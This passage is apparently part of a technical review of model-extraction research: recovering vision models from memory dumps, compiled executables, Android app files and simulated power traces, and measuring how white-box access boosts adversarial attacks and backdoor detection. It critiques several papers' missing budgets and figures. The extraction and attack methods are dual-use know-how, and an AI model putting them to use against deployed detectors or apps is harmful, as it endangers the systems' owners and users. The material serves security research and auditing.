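- The perturbation budget, or the patch's area as a share of the object, along with a control that uses random noise or a plain patch of the same size.
- The images used to make the attack and those used to test it, and how independent they are. Two hundred frames from one short video are much less informative than 200 separate scenes.
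- The attacker's access to the model, and how the attacker gets the altered image or patch in front of it.

An evaluation of a recovered model must also include the same attack computed on a public surrogate model, with the same budget and images. The difference between the two success rates measures how much the attacker gained by recovering the weights.

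## A drone's detector recovered from memory

The 82.3% success rate comes from *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026), which describes ZEN, a program that rebuilds a working model from a computer's memory by recovering its weights and the code that runs them. In the paper's example, a drone developer added custom layers to a public detector and trained it for the drone's surroundings. Before the drone goes into wide use, an investigator has to check whether the detector contains a backdoor or is vulnerable to adversarial examples. The developer doesn't cooperate, so the investigator starts with black-box access.

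The developer has also encrypted the weights and disguised the model's design, which makes the program file hard to analyse. But this kind of encryption only protects a model in storage, because the drone must decrypt the weights to use them. While the detector runs, the unencrypted weights are in memory along with the code, and an investigator who can copy the memory can look for the model there. Analysts already use this technique, called memory forensics, to find malware or reconstruct what someone did on a device.

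In the experiment, the team ran the detector on a workstation rather than a drone, and copied the workstation's memory. The workstation had 64 GB of memory and an Nvidia A6000 graphics card. The detector was HIC-YOLOv5, a published variant of YOLOv5 for small objects, which the team trained on VisDrone, a public collection of pictures taken from drones.

### Why the weights were not enough

In the scenario, the investigator first tries AiP, an earlier tool from the same Georgia Tech laboratory, introduced in *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024). AiP finds the detector's 34 layers, the connections between them, and 9.3 million weights in 230 tensors, or arrays of numbers. These include everything the detector learned in training, but they don't yet make a model that runs, because the network also needs each layer's code, which determines what it does with the weights.

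Machine-learning frameworks come with code for standard layers, but HIC-YOLOv5 also has custom layers, including one called involution. A standard convolution passes the same small filters over the whole image, and its weights are the values in those filters. Involution uses its weights to compute a new filter for each position in the image. Anyone who loaded those weights into a convolution by mistake would get the wrong output, even if the weights had the right shape.

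Engineers often move models between programs in ONNX, a common file format with built-in definitions for standard layers. A custom layer needs its own definition, which AiP does not recover. Oygenblik and colleagues report that export to ONNX therefore failed for 13 of the 14 customised models in their study. The exception was YOLOv5-KD, whose developers had changed the model's training procedure but barely changed its layers.

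ONNX failed because the code for the custom layers was missing, not because the format cannot hold such models. A skilled engineer could work out what these layers do and rewrite them by hand, but finding them is difficult. The system running the detector had 59,054 functions and 1,109 classes (bundles of functions and data) in memory, most from general-purpose libraries. The team adds that Python decompilers, which turn compiled code back into source code, make too many errors to solve the problem.

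### Matching the detector to a public model

Developers rarely write a model from scratch, and ZEN relies on this. If the investigator can identify the public model the developer started from, they can download its code and only have to recover the developer's changes from memory.

ZEN first recovers the weights and layers with existing methods such as AiP. It then collects the code in memory and keeps the parts that refer to the recovered layers, along with any functions those parts call. For the drone's detector, this left 342 functions and 22 classes. The code is bytecode, the instructions that Python produces from source code before running it, so ZEN doesn't need the source.

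ZEN uses the weights, layers and code together as a fingerprint, which it compares with those of known public models. It calculates two similarity scores between 0 and 1, one for the network's structure, such as the types, shapes and connections of its layers, and one for the code. Against YOLOv5, the drone's detector scored 0.82 for structure and 0.98 for code, which ZEN combined into 0.94. Its average against the other public models was 0.15. The published scores fit a formula in which code counts for three quarters of the total.

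Another model in the study, YOLOv8-SPD, shows why code counts for so much. It is a variant of YOLOv8 cut from 25.8 million weights to 3.5 million. Its structure scored 0.46 against YOLOv8 and 0.58 against YOLOv5, so a comparison of structure alone would have wrongly picked YOLOv5. Its code scored 0.63 against YOLOv8 and 0.15 against YOLOv5, so adding code gave the correct match, YOLOv8.

Once ZEN has a match, it lists the differences. Compared with YOLOv5, the drone's detector had nine new classes, eight new functions and three altered functions. The new and altered functions make up 3.2% of the detector's 342 functions, but the ONNX export could not work without the added code. The investigator installs the public YOLOv5, which brings most of the supporting libraries with it, and ZEN inserts the recovered code while the program runs. With its original weights, the rebuilt detector had an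 mAP50 of 0.413 on the test images, the same as before recovery.

A copy with the same weights and code should reproduce nearly every output of the original detector, including its errors, although an equal mAP alone doesn't prove that two detectors make the same mistakes. The results for the other models support this expectation. ZEN rebuilt all 21 models in the study, seven public and 14 customised, and every vision model scored exactly the same before and after. Some small language models differed by up to 0.02 in their loss, which the team attributes to having resumed the models' training.

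ZEN also matched every model to the right public original, including one in which 83.3% of the functions had changed. The task was easier than an investigator's would be, because every test model came from one of the seven public models in the library. An investigator can add a public model to the library by running it and copying the memory, but only after suspecting that it is relevant.

### What the 82.3% could mean

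Once the rebuilt detector was running, the team attacked it with FGSM. (They write "FGSN" but cite the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues.) They report a success rate of 82.3%, but the main text doesn't give the perturbation budget, the definition of success, the number of images or the part of the detector's loss that the attack targeted. The five appendices, which cover similarity scores, evasion, memory acquisition, forensic evidence and ethics, don't give these details either. In their conference slides, Oygenblik and colleagues use a self-driving car as the example and don't mention the attack.

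The missing definition matters a great deal for VisDrone, whose pictures often show dozens of small objects. Suppose that the detector finds 50 objects in every picture and that the attack hides each one independently, with the same probability. The strength of attack needed for a success rate of 82.3% then depends on what counts as a success:

| What counts as a success | Share of found objects that the attack hides |
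|---|---|
| A picture that loses at least one of its 50 detections | 3.4% |
| Any object that the detector misses, if it found 60% of all objects before the attack | 70.5% |
| A found object that the detector now misses | 82.3% |
| A picture that loses all 50 detections | 99.6% |

The attack hides about one object in thirty under the loosest definition and nearly every object under the strictest. Real attacks don't hide objects independently, so the percentages would differ, but the range would still be wide.

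The second row is a real possibility because the detector probably misses many objects even without an attack. Its mAP50 of 0.413 is well below the 0.568 the study gives for ordinary YOLOv5 on COCO photographs. VisDrone is harder than COCO, and 0.413 was the best result among the study's five VisDrone detectors. The team doesn't report recall, so the 60% in the table is an assumption.

Without the budget, readers also can't judge how visible the changes were. An 82.3% success rate would be impressive at 2/255 but unremarkable at 32/255. A test with random noise of the same size would have helped, especially since noise alone might hide some small objects, which cover few pixels.

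The most important missing test for judging the danger of recovery is an attack from a surrogate model. HIC-YOLOv5 and VisDrone are both public, so an outsider could have trained a similar detector without access to the workstation's memory and used it to craft adversarial examples. Those examples might have achieved much of the 82.3%, or very little of it. A real developer would probably have used private training images and unpublished layers. An outsider's surrogate would then resemble the target less, and a recovered copy would be more useful to an attacker.

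The result shows that the recovered copy supports gradient computation, and even a 20% success rate would have shown this. Measuring mAP requires only a forward pass, but FGSM also needs a backward pass through every layer, including the custom ones, which some programs for running finished models cannot do. The team ran FGSM on only one of the 21 models. However, the other vision models use the same kind of framework, which computes derivatives automatically, so there is little reason to expect them to behave differently.

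The investigator can't conclude from a high attack success rate that this drone's detector is worse than others, because ordinary detectors usually fail against an attacker who has their weights. A useful audit would compare several detectors under the same attack, or find the smallest budget at which each one fails.

### Recovery as a tool for defenders

The 2024 study of AiP offers better evidence of what recovery adds, although it concerns backdoor detection rather than adversarial examples. Investigators cannot count on access to the internals of a failed system, as members of the team explained in Gizmodo's *Forensics tool reanimates the brains of AIs that fail*. Even a helpful developer may not have the right model, because some systems continue to learn after they leave the factory, and their updated weights exist only on the device.

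Oygenblik and colleagues simulated a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign and crashes. They trained two traffic-sign classifiers, ResNet152 and MobileNetV1, then kept training them on new batches of images, as a car that learns on the road might. In some runs, 6%, 10% or 16% of the images in a batch carried a trigger that trained the classifier to output "speed limit". The trigger was a patch, a pattern, a small group of pixels or a watermark. The team then looked for this backdoor in two ways.

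The black-box method, AEVA, used only the classifier's predictions, while the white-box method, Neural Cleanse, needed the model that AiP had recovered. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign any image to that class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. The search uses gradients with respect to the pixels, much as an adversarial attack does.

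| | AEVA, black-box | Neural Cleanse, on the recovered model |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors found | 0 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Models with a second class wrongly flagged | 0 | 4 |
| Time per model | 41 to 58 hours | 1.4 to 1.6 hours |

The team describes 32 backdoored models, but their results list 24, plus eight clean ones that neither method flagged. Even with recovery, which added up to six hours per model, the white-box route was still much faster. For the four false alarms, the team could tell which class had the real backdoor by comparing the sizes of the changes.

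The difference of 24 to 0 comes from testing only one method of each kind, so a different black-box method might do better. AEVA's highest score for the "speed limit" class was 2.57, below its threshold of 4.0 for declaring a backdoor. In nine of the 24 models, the trigger fooled the classifier less than 13% of the time, so missing those backdoors was not much of a failure. But AEVA also missed the patch triggers, which worked more than 98% of the time.

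White-box access probably matters more for investigating a backdoor than for crafting adversarial examples. An attacker without the weights can use a surrogate model, but an investigator would learn nothing about the backdoor from a surrogate, because the backdoor exists only in the tampered model's weights. A developer could give the investigator the same advantage as AiP by handing over the running model, so memory forensics is useful when the developer can't or won't do that.

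The white-box result also depends on an accurate copy. AiP recovered all the weights of 30 models, covering five designs on three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch. The largest had 94.6 million weights. Every copy had the same accuracy as the original, and recovery took between 74 seconds and about six hours. In another test, the team copied the memory every five minutes while two models were training, and added poisoned images partway through to plant a backdoor. The MobileNetV2 model's accuracy on clean images stayed near 95% throughout, while the trigger's success rate rose from almost nothing to about 98%. Monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the backdoor, which remained after the training images were clean again. The recovered copies reproduced both the accuracy and the trigger's success rate at every step.

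ZEN extends this kind of audit to models with custom layers, which AiP can recover but not run. Oygenblik and colleagues did not repeat the backdoor tests on their 21 models. Their second example is a licence dispute, in which the owner of YOLOv8 suspects another company of building a product on it without permission. They used YOLOv10, a legitimate successor, as the suspect. Its structure scored 0.34 against YOLOv8, but its code scored 0.92, and ZEN found modules in memory that carried the name of YOLOv8's developer, Ultralytics. In a Georgia Tech announcement, Oygenblik names backdoor testing and proof of licence violations as ZEN's two main uses.

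### What the method requires of the device

Both tools start from a complete, readable copy of a running system's memory. In the scenario, the investigator has the drone and a tool that can make the copy. A thief who captured a drone would also need such a tool, and would have to use it before the drone lost power, since ordinary working memory loses its contents soon afterwards. The thief would mainly use the copy to attack other drones with the same detector, because someone who fully controls a drone has simpler ways to make it fail.

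Oygenblik and colleagues assume that the hardware does not encrypt its memory or check the running software for interference. Some processors can do both. Others have protected areas that even the operating system cannot read, and a model that runs entirely inside one would not appear in an ordinary memory copy. Oygenblik and colleagues acknowledged this limit for AiP in 2024 and said it applies to all memory forensics. If investigators could copy the protected area, AiP should work on it as usual.

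Disguising the software is a weaker defence, according to the ZEN study. A developer can rename layers, add useless code or make the program's flow harder to follow, but the model must still call the standard functions that run it on the graphics card. Loading several decoy models would use up memory and slow the system down. The team argued these points but did not test ZEN on a deliberately disguised system. The arguments also depend on a known operating system, known graphics hardware and a common machine-learning framework. If a developer wrote a new framework, the investigator would first have to analyse its data structures.

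ZEN assumes that the detector runs in Python, which is the assumption most likely to fail on a real drone. It relies on Python keeping functions in memory as separate objects, with names and other details attached, and letting a running program replace them. Developers of small devices often convert a finished model into compiled C or C++ code, which runs faster and uses less memory. The team believes ZEN's approach could also work on compiled code, by altering the program before it starts, but has not built such a version.

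## Compiled models and phone apps

ZEN requires models that run in Python, but many models in phones and small devices don't. Before release, developers convert them into a form that can label an image but can't calculate the gradient, which measures how the label depends on each pixel. Someone who copies such a model has its weights but can't run FGSM or PGD on it, because both attacks need the gradient. Two research teams restored the missing gradients and compared attacks with and without them.

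### What a shipped model leaves out

To compute a gradient, software needs a derivative for every step in the network and the intermediate values from the forward pass. A finished product doesn't change its weights, so its developer can leave out both to save memory and time.

A deep-learning compiler takes a description of the network, often in the ONNX format, and turns it into machine code for a particular type of processor. It first simplifies the network as a whole, for instance by merging a convolution with the addition that follows it. It then looks for the fastest code for each step, which can mean storing the weights in a different order so that the processor can load several at once. In the finished program, each step is a machine-code function. The weights are still there, but nothing labels the layers or gives their types, sizes and connections. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022),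 in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, studied three such compilers: TVM, Glow and NNFusion, which they attribute to Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft.

Phone apps more often keep the model as a data file. TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), Google's format for phones, stores the layers and weights in a file that a small program on the phone reads and runs. The format is public, so anyone with the file can read its contents. However, the program on the phone offers no way to get gradients or intermediate values. Many of these files are quantised, meaning they hold 8-bit whole numbers where the original model had 32-bit floating-point numbers. A stored number q stands for (q − z) × s, where z and s are constants in the same file. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main frameworks for training models, don't compute derivatives for 8-bit whole numbers.

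A compiled model computes nearly the same function as the original and has nearly the same gradients, but it lacks the code to calculate them. An attacker who can move the layers and weights back into an ordinary framework can calculate the gradients again. This differs from gradient masking, where the model's gradients themselves mislead an attacker.

### BTD and the compiled classifier

Liu and colleagues built BTD, a decompiler that rebuilds the original model from a program compiled for x86 processors, the type in most desktop computers and servers. BTD uses the fact that a convolution computes the same thing however the compiler writes its code.

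BTD first uses a trained classifier to predict which kind of layer each function performs. It then finds the connections between layers by running the program on an image, which can be meaningless, and tracing how the output of one function becomes the input of the next. For layers with weights, BTD works out the formula that links one output number to the inputs and weights, and infers the layer's dimensions from that formula.

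For example, BTD first inferred that one convolution had 8.44 output channels, which is impossible. Based on the neighbouring layers, it had 64 input channels and 128 output channels, and its formula contained 576 multiplications for each output number. Dividing 576 by 64 gives 9, so the filters had to be 3 by 3. BTD has rules for spotting impossible shapes and can correct an error like this automatically.

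The team tested BTD on 65 compiled programs, which took 60 hours in total. One of the models, VGG16, has 138 million weights. Almost all the recovered models behaved exactly like the originals when the team compiled them again.

To compare attacks, the team used TVM at its highest optimisation level to compile ResNet18, a widely used image classifier with 11.7 million weights. They recovered the model with BTD, loaded it into PyTorch and ran PGD on ImageNet photographs, with 40 steps per image and a budget of 0.3. They also attacked the compiled program with a leading black-box method. In 20 minutes, PGD produced 34,780 adversarial examples and the black-box method produced 228.

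These totals measure speed. PGD produced about 29 adversarial examples per second and the black-box method about one every five seconds. The appendices that describe the experiment don't say how many images each method tried, so the success rate per image can't be calculated from the totals. Given enough time, the black-box method might also have succeeded on most images, because the perturbation budget of 0.3 (about 76/255) was almost ten times the common budget of 8/255.

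Some of the difference may come from hardware. The recovered copy could run on a graphics card, which processes many images at once, while the compiled program was built for an ordinary processor. A fairer test would have also run the black-box method on the recovered copy, using only its outputs. The difference between the two attacks would then come from the gradients alone.

Speed matters little to an attacker who needs only one altered picture and can wait five seconds for it. But a universal perturbation or a thorough audit can require work on many thousands of images, and at a ratio of 150 to 1, a day's work with gradients would take five months without them. The black-box attacker in this experiment also had an advantage over most outsiders, because they had the program on their own computer and could query it without limit. The operator of an online service can charge for queries,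 restrict them or notice suspicious activity.

The team doesn't say in the appendices whether it ran PGD on the first recovered copy of ResNet18 or on a repaired one. In the results, the first copy behaves differently from the original, and the repaired copy behaves identically. BTD recovered 99.37% of the model's weights correctly. The remaining 0.63% is about 74,000 weights, which fits a single faulty layer, since a layer with 128 3×3 filters over 64 channels has 73,728. If the repair required information from the original model, a real attacker would have had to work with the faulty copy.

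The appendices also don't report whether the team tried the 34,780 images on the compiled program. The team ran PGD on the copy, so some of the images may fool the copy but not the compiled program. The count of 228 doesn't have this problem, because the black-box method attacked the compiled program directly.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues used DeepInversion, a technique that creates images from what a model has learned, so that someone can train a new model on them without the original training data. With gradients from the recovered ResNet18, DeepInversion produced good-quality images. When the team replaced the gradients with a trial-and-error search on the compiled program, it produced only noise.

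### Decompilers since BTD

Liu and colleagues left two large gaps. BTD handles only x86 programs, although most phones and many small devices use ARM processors, and the team did not test it on quantised models. *DnD* (2022), published at about the same time, describes a decompiler for several types of processor, but Liu and colleagues argue that it doesn't examine the effects of compiler optimisation in much depth.

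Some of DnD's developers went on to build NeuroScope, which identifies layers from how the program behaves as it runs rather than from its code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025) report in *NeuroScope* that they recovered a model from a proprietary program built with a closed-source compiler, and that this made gray-box attacks possible. This result is closer to a commercial product than BTD's tests on public models, but "gray-box" suggests that the attacker still lacked some of what a white-box attack requires.

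Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, question how well BTD recognises layers. They found that 57.9% of its training data for TVM also appeared in its test data, and 18.3% for Glow. They removed the overlap, retrained BTD's classifier and tested it on six models. The retrained classifier identified between 55% and 70% of the layers in fully optimised TVM programs on average, depending on the compiler version. When Li and colleagues corrected the layer types by hand, BTD's copies matched the originals again, so the rest of the method still worked.

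Measuring accuracy entry by entry can hide this kind of error. A classifier that chooses among 20 layer types can give its answer as 20 yes-or-no entries. If it picks the wrong type, two entries are wrong and 18 are right, so it scores 90%. By this measure, the retrained classifier scored above 94% on average for every compiler version, even though it often named the wrong layer.

NeuroDeX, Li and colleagues' own decompiler, uses a language model (GPT-4o) to identify the layers in decompiled code. Newer language models might do this better. Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 programs compiled from 12 models for x86 and ARM processors. After some repairs, the copies recovered from the 88 programs without quantisation were nearly identical to the originals. Copies of the eight quantised programs gave the same top answer as the originals 72% of the time on average.

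The lower figure matters for small devices, where quantisation is common. For some quantised programs, NeuroDeX could recover each layer's weights only up to an unknown scale factor, and had to estimate these factors by training on the program's outputs. Li and colleagues' evaluation covers the accuracy, speed, range and robustness of recovery but not adversarial attacks, so the 34,780 and 228 from BTD remain the best-known comparison for compiled models.

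### REOM and the models in Android apps

A model is easier to recover from a TFLite file than from a compiled program because the file still lists the layers. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024), Zhou, Gao and colleagues, a different team from NumbOD's, tested how often they could get gradients from such files. They downloaded 173,905 Android apps published on Google Play in 2021 and 2022. Only 674 contained TFLite code, and the team extracted 244 models from these.

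They first tried existing tools, which convert a model from TFLite to ONNX and then from ONNX to PyTorch. This worked for only 16 of the 244 models. Most of the failures came from adjustments developers make for phones, such as quantisation. The team's program, REOM, repairs the ONNX version before the second conversion. It permanently converts the 8-bit weights back to floating-point numbers and replaces layers that PyTorch can't handle with combinations of simpler ones.

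One of REOM's replacements resembles the remedy that Athalye and colleagues used against masked gradients. A quantised model rounds values to whole numbers as they pass from layer to layer. REOM leaves out the rounding and uses a division, an addition and a limit on the range, all of which PyTorch can differentiate. Unlike the earlier remedy, this replacement also changes the forward pass, so the output differs slightly from the quantised model's.

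REOM converted 226 of the 244 models, or 92.6%. The other 18 had custom or outdated layers for which it found no equivalent. For most of the converted models, the outputs differed from those of the original by less than 0.1% of the output range, but this test used random inputs, not real images.

The team attacked nine image classifiers rather than the 226 models. They chose these nine from an earlier study of apps and from TensorFlow Hub, Google's library of public models, because they could find large sets of test images for them. The classifiers recognise fruit, skin cancer, the ImageNet classes, sign language, plants, cassava diseases, other plant diseases, insects and birds. The converted models' accuracy on the test images was within 1.4 percentage points of the originals'.

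For each classifier, Zhou and colleagues ran 400 steps of PGD on the converted model and on a surrogate, then tested the resulting images on the original TFLite model. For the surrogate, they found a similar public model and fine-tuned it for the same task. They counted an attack as successful if the original model classified the image correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards.

The budget was of a different kind from the one in most of the experiments so far. Instead of limiting each pixel value, the team limited the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. The table gives the success rates for PGD at the smallest and largest of the team's three budgets:

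| Classifier | Converted model, ℓ2 = 0.01 | Surrogate, ℓ2 = 0.01 | Converted model, ℓ2 = 1.0 | Surrogate, ℓ2 = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 2.9% | 0% | 99.6% | 4.0% |
| Skin cancer | 1.9% | 0% | 100% | 3.0% |
| ImageNet | 89.0% | 4.6% | 99.7% | 10.2% |
| Sign language | 0.6% | 0% | 100% | 12.4% |
| Plants | 72.3% | 2.6% | 99.9% | 41.4% |
| Cassava diseases | 58.0% | 1.3% | 99.9% | 30.9% |
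| Other plant diseases | 0.8% | 0% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Insects | 41.8% | 0.6% | 96.3% | 23.9% |
| Birds | 56.0% | 1.3% | 99.5% | 27.7% |

With the larger budget, attacks using gradients from the converted models fooled every classifier at least 96% of the time, while attacks using the surrogates succeeded between 2% and 41% of the time. The difference was even larger when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label. These attacks succeeded 72% to 100% of the time with the converted models at a distance of 1.0, and less than 11% of the time with any surrogate.

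According to the study's abstract, REOM raised the attack success rate from 10.23% to 89.03% with a perturbation a hundred times smaller. Both figures are for PGD on the ImageNet classifier, but the first is for the surrogate at a distance of 1.0 and the second is for the converted model at 0.01. The ImageNet classifier was also by far the most fragile of the nine models. At a distance of 0.01, the attack succeeded less than 3% of the time on four of the others.

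*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) repeats the two percentages in a review of attacks on phones and small devices. It lists them next to the 244 TFLite models and describes 10.23% as the result of ordinary black-box techniques. The original study supports only the claims that REOM could convert most of the models and that, for nine classifiers, the converted copy was a much better source of gradients than one particular surrogate. A reader of the review could easily conclude that the team had attacked hundreds of real apps with an 89% success rate.

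### How small the budgets were

The size of the difference also depends on the attack budgets, which were far smaller than usual. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, FGSM with the common setting of ε = 8/255 changes a 224 by 224 colour image by an ℓ2 distance of about 12. The largest budget that Zhou and colleagues used for PGD was about a twelfth of that.

A budget of 0.01 may be too small to store in an ordinary image file. If k values each change by the smallest possible step, 1/255, the ℓ2 distance is √k/255, so a distance of 0.01 allows changes to at most six of the image's 150,528 values. The attack behind the 89.03% therefore probably fed unrounded numbers directly into the model. If someone saved the altered picture and opened it in an app, rounding would remove nearly all of the perturbation. A distance of 1.0 is less of a problem because it allows one-step changes to about 65,000 values.

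Such small budgets put surrogates at a disadvantage, because a transferred perturbation usually has to be larger to have the same effect. In Tramèr and colleagues' Inception experiments, a single step computed on another model doubled the error rate, with a budget corresponding to an ℓ2 distance of about 24 for a 224 by 224 image. Zhou and colleagues did test two black-box methods at a distance of 15, but only to confirm that the converted models reacted like the originals. They don't report how the surrogates performed at that distance.

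Having the weights clearly helps an attacker who must keep the changes extremely small or force a particular wrong answer. The advantage is probably smaller if the attacker can make larger changes and accept any wrong answer, but these results don't show by how much.

### Finding the public model behind an app

An attacker can also skip the conversion and use information in the app to trace the model's origins. App developers usually fine-tune a public model, which leaves much of its structure and many of its weights intact. The public version runs in an ordinary framework, so anyone who identifies it can compute its gradients.

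Smart App Attack (2022) identifies the public model and how the developer fine-tuned it, then builds a similar two-class model and uses that to craft adversarial examples. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a review of research on AI models in phones, that the attack succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps with fine-tuned models (72%). The review's first author also helped develop the attack.

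The 72% is a share of apps, while the percentages for REOM are shares of images, so comparing them doesn't show which route is stronger. An app might count as broken if the attack fooled it on only some of the test images. REOM fails when a model contains custom layers, and Smart App Attack depends on finding a closely related public model.

An attacker who can't read the model file can still have the app label a set of images and train a surrogate model on the answers. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, one team attacked ten real apps this way, with an average success rate of 66.6%. The surrogates in the REOM study reached only 2% to 41%. The two studies probably used different budgets and test images, but the result makes it hard to argue that surrogates are weak in general.

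Huang and colleagues describe an attack on iPhone apps that uses the Android version of the same app to build the surrogate. A developer who protects the model in only one version may therefore gain little.

The reviews label these attacks inconsistently. Huang and colleagues describe Smart App Attack as gray-box. Tsiatsikas and colleagues do the same in their text, but their table lists it as black-box and lists an earlier attack based on similar public models as white-box. Averaging the "white-box" and "black-box" results in such a table would not measure how much access to the weights helps an attacker.

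### How many apps protect their models

All of these methods, except the surrogates used as a last resort, start with a model file that the attacker can read. Developers can keep the file unreadable with encryption or secure hardware, and several studies provide some evidence of how often they do.

The largest study is from 2024 and covers more than 200,000 Android apps. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that its researchers extracted 16,500 models. By searching the app packages, they could extract 48.81% of all models but only 33.83% of the unique ones. This suggests that models shared by many apps are less well protected, perhaps because they are already public. The models that are easiest to extract may therefore be the least confidential.

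Another study from 2024 tested whether an attacker could use a model without fully understanding it. Its tool, DeMistify, found the model in an app along with the code needed to run it, and got the models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.7%) working. As with the drone's detector, encryption is less of an obstacle once the model is running. But an attacker who can run a model doesn't necessarily have its gradients, so the success rate measures how many apps an attacker could query freely, not how many are open to white-box attacks.

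The REOM study provides weaker evidence, with 244 models from 674 apps that contain TFLite code (36%). The other 430 apps did not necessarily protect their models, since an app can download its model after installation or include TFLite code without using it.

Neither of the two 2026 reviews contains a newer count, and the apps in the REOM study are from 2021 and 2022. The figures also measure different things, so they don't show whether protection has become more common. They suggest that between a third and a half of the models in Android apps were readable with little effort. The rest are harder to extract. The study of 200,000 apps found that methods that extract models from memory or from physical measurements often worked in tests but failed on real apps.

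### Getting the altered image into an app

An attacker with perfect gradients still has to get the altered image to the model. Huang and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to adversarial attacks on phones. The user normally decides where to point the camera and which pictures to open in the app, and an outsider can't add a perturbation to a photo that someone else is taking.

An attacker who can distribute a modified version of the app that alters every image before the model receives it does not need gradients. In a 2023 study that Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe, the attackers inserted code that tampered with image-preparation steps such as resizing and rotation. They succeeded against 81.56% of 320 apps without knowing anything about the models.

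Adversarial examples make more sense when the attacker supplies the image. Someone might want to fool an app on their own phone that checks documents or photos, or send a picture to a person whose phone scans incoming images, as Google's SafetyCore can. But the app may shrink, crop or compress the picture before classifying it, and a perturbation calculated for the model's input may not survive.

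TIM, a testing tool from 2024, deals with this by recovering the app's image-handling code along with the model. Like REOM, it rebuilds the model in a form that computes gradients, so a tester can account for the app's own processing. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that 47% of the commercial apps tested with TIM were potentially vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Zhou and colleagues achieved much higher success rates, 96% to 100%, by feeding images straight to the model. Their rates count images rather than apps, but a test of the whole app is closer to what an attacker would face.

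## Attacks from an imperfect copy

ZEN, BTD and REOM rebuild a model from its stored weights, so most of their copies behave almost exactly like the original. Other methods produce less exact copies, either because they recover some weights wrongly or because they train a new network on the original's outputs. An attacker can compute gradients through any of these copies, but whether the resulting images fool the original depends on the copy's fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the original's outputs, including its errors.

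Accuracy is a poor guide to a copy's fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the original. Two classifiers that each get 84% of images right may agree on as few as 68% of them if they fail on different images. *DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) uses a scale with four grades. An exact copy has the same architecture and weights as the original, and a functionally equivalent copy gives the same output for every input. A high-fidelity copy agrees with the original on most relevant inputs, while a task-accurate copy only matches the original's accuracy. One way to test fidelity is to make adversarial examples on one model and try them on the other.

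### Estimating weights from power measurements

A processor's power consumption varies slightly with the data it handles, and since the 1990s researchers have used this to recover secret keys from smart cards. In correlation power analysis, the attacker records the power consumption while the device processes many known inputs. They then take one secret number at a time, calculate how the power should have varied under each possible value, and keep the value that best fits the recordings. The same method can recover a model's weights one at a time, with the attacker using the values already found to estimate the next.

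Several studies have recovered weights from power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, but mostly from very small models or the first layers of larger ones. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, asked whether this method could recover a complete trained network. They simulated all the measurements, using the true weights to calculate what a perfect instrument would record, and added no noise in most tests. They also assumed the attacker knew the architecture.

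Their main target was an eight-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with about 550,000 weights and 84.45% accuracy. They tried two common leakage models, which are assumptions about how power consumption depends on data. In the Hamming weight model, it depends on how many bits of a number are 1, and in the Hamming distance model, it depends on how many bits change when one number replaces another.

Under these ideal conditions, fewer than ten measurements are enough to recover a key for the standard cipher AES. For the classifier, some recovered weights in several of the deeper layers were still wrong even after 150,000 measurements.

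Rounding is one reason the copy is imperfect. The classifier stores each running sum of weights times inputs as a 16-bit floating-point number. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.008 apart, so a much smaller change to a product usually disappears when the processor adds the product to the sum. Two neighbouring candidates for a weight then produce the same sum and the same power consumption. This happened on about half of the inputs for the second weight in a sum, and on nearly all of them for weights late in a long sum.

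The data also becomes less varied in deeper layers, because a classifier reduces many different pictures to a few classes. Power analysis needs that variety to tell candidates apart. Qaiss and colleagues got better results with natural images than with the random inputs used in earlier studies. Some of those studies also attacked networks with random weights. In the simulation, the values inside such networks either overflowed or shrank towards zero, and recovery failed completely from the fourth or fifth layer onwards. Tests on the early layers of random networks are therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to recover a trained one.

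### How well approximate copies attack the original

A recovered classifier can work as well as the original even if its weights are slightly wrong, unlike an AES key, which is useless with one wrong bit. In simulation, the recovered copy was about as accurate as the target with 5,000 measurements under the Hamming distance model, or 20,000 under the Hamming weight model.

Qaiss and colleagues then ran PGD with a budget of 5/255 and 75 steps of 2/255, starting from a random point. They computed the attacks on an exact copy, on a surrogate trained on CIFAR-10 and on the approximate copies, and tested them against the original. Attacks from the surrogate succeeded less often than attacks from the exact copy. Attacks from the approximate copies succeeded about as often as those from the exact copy, again with 5,000 measurements under the Hamming distance model and 20,000 under the Hamming weight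 model. The team shows the success rates only in a chart, so the comparison is approximate.

The surrogate trained on the same public collection of pictures as the target, an advantage many attackers would lack. A surrogate trained on other pictures might have done worse, which would make the approximate copies look even better by comparison.

Another experiment shows why accuracy can't replace a transfer test. The team kept the first layers of a recovered model, reset the rest and retrained the network until its accuracy was within 1.1 percentage points of the target's. They repeated this with different numbers of recovered layers and used each copy to attack the target. The copies were about equally accurate, but attacks succeeded more often from copies with more recovered layers. With few recovered layers, the success rate approached that of an ordinary surrogate.

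The number of measurements grew quickly with the depth of the network:

| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free measurements needed to match the target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have a similar number of weights, so depth seems to matter more than size. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 would have cost over $5,000 in rented computing time.

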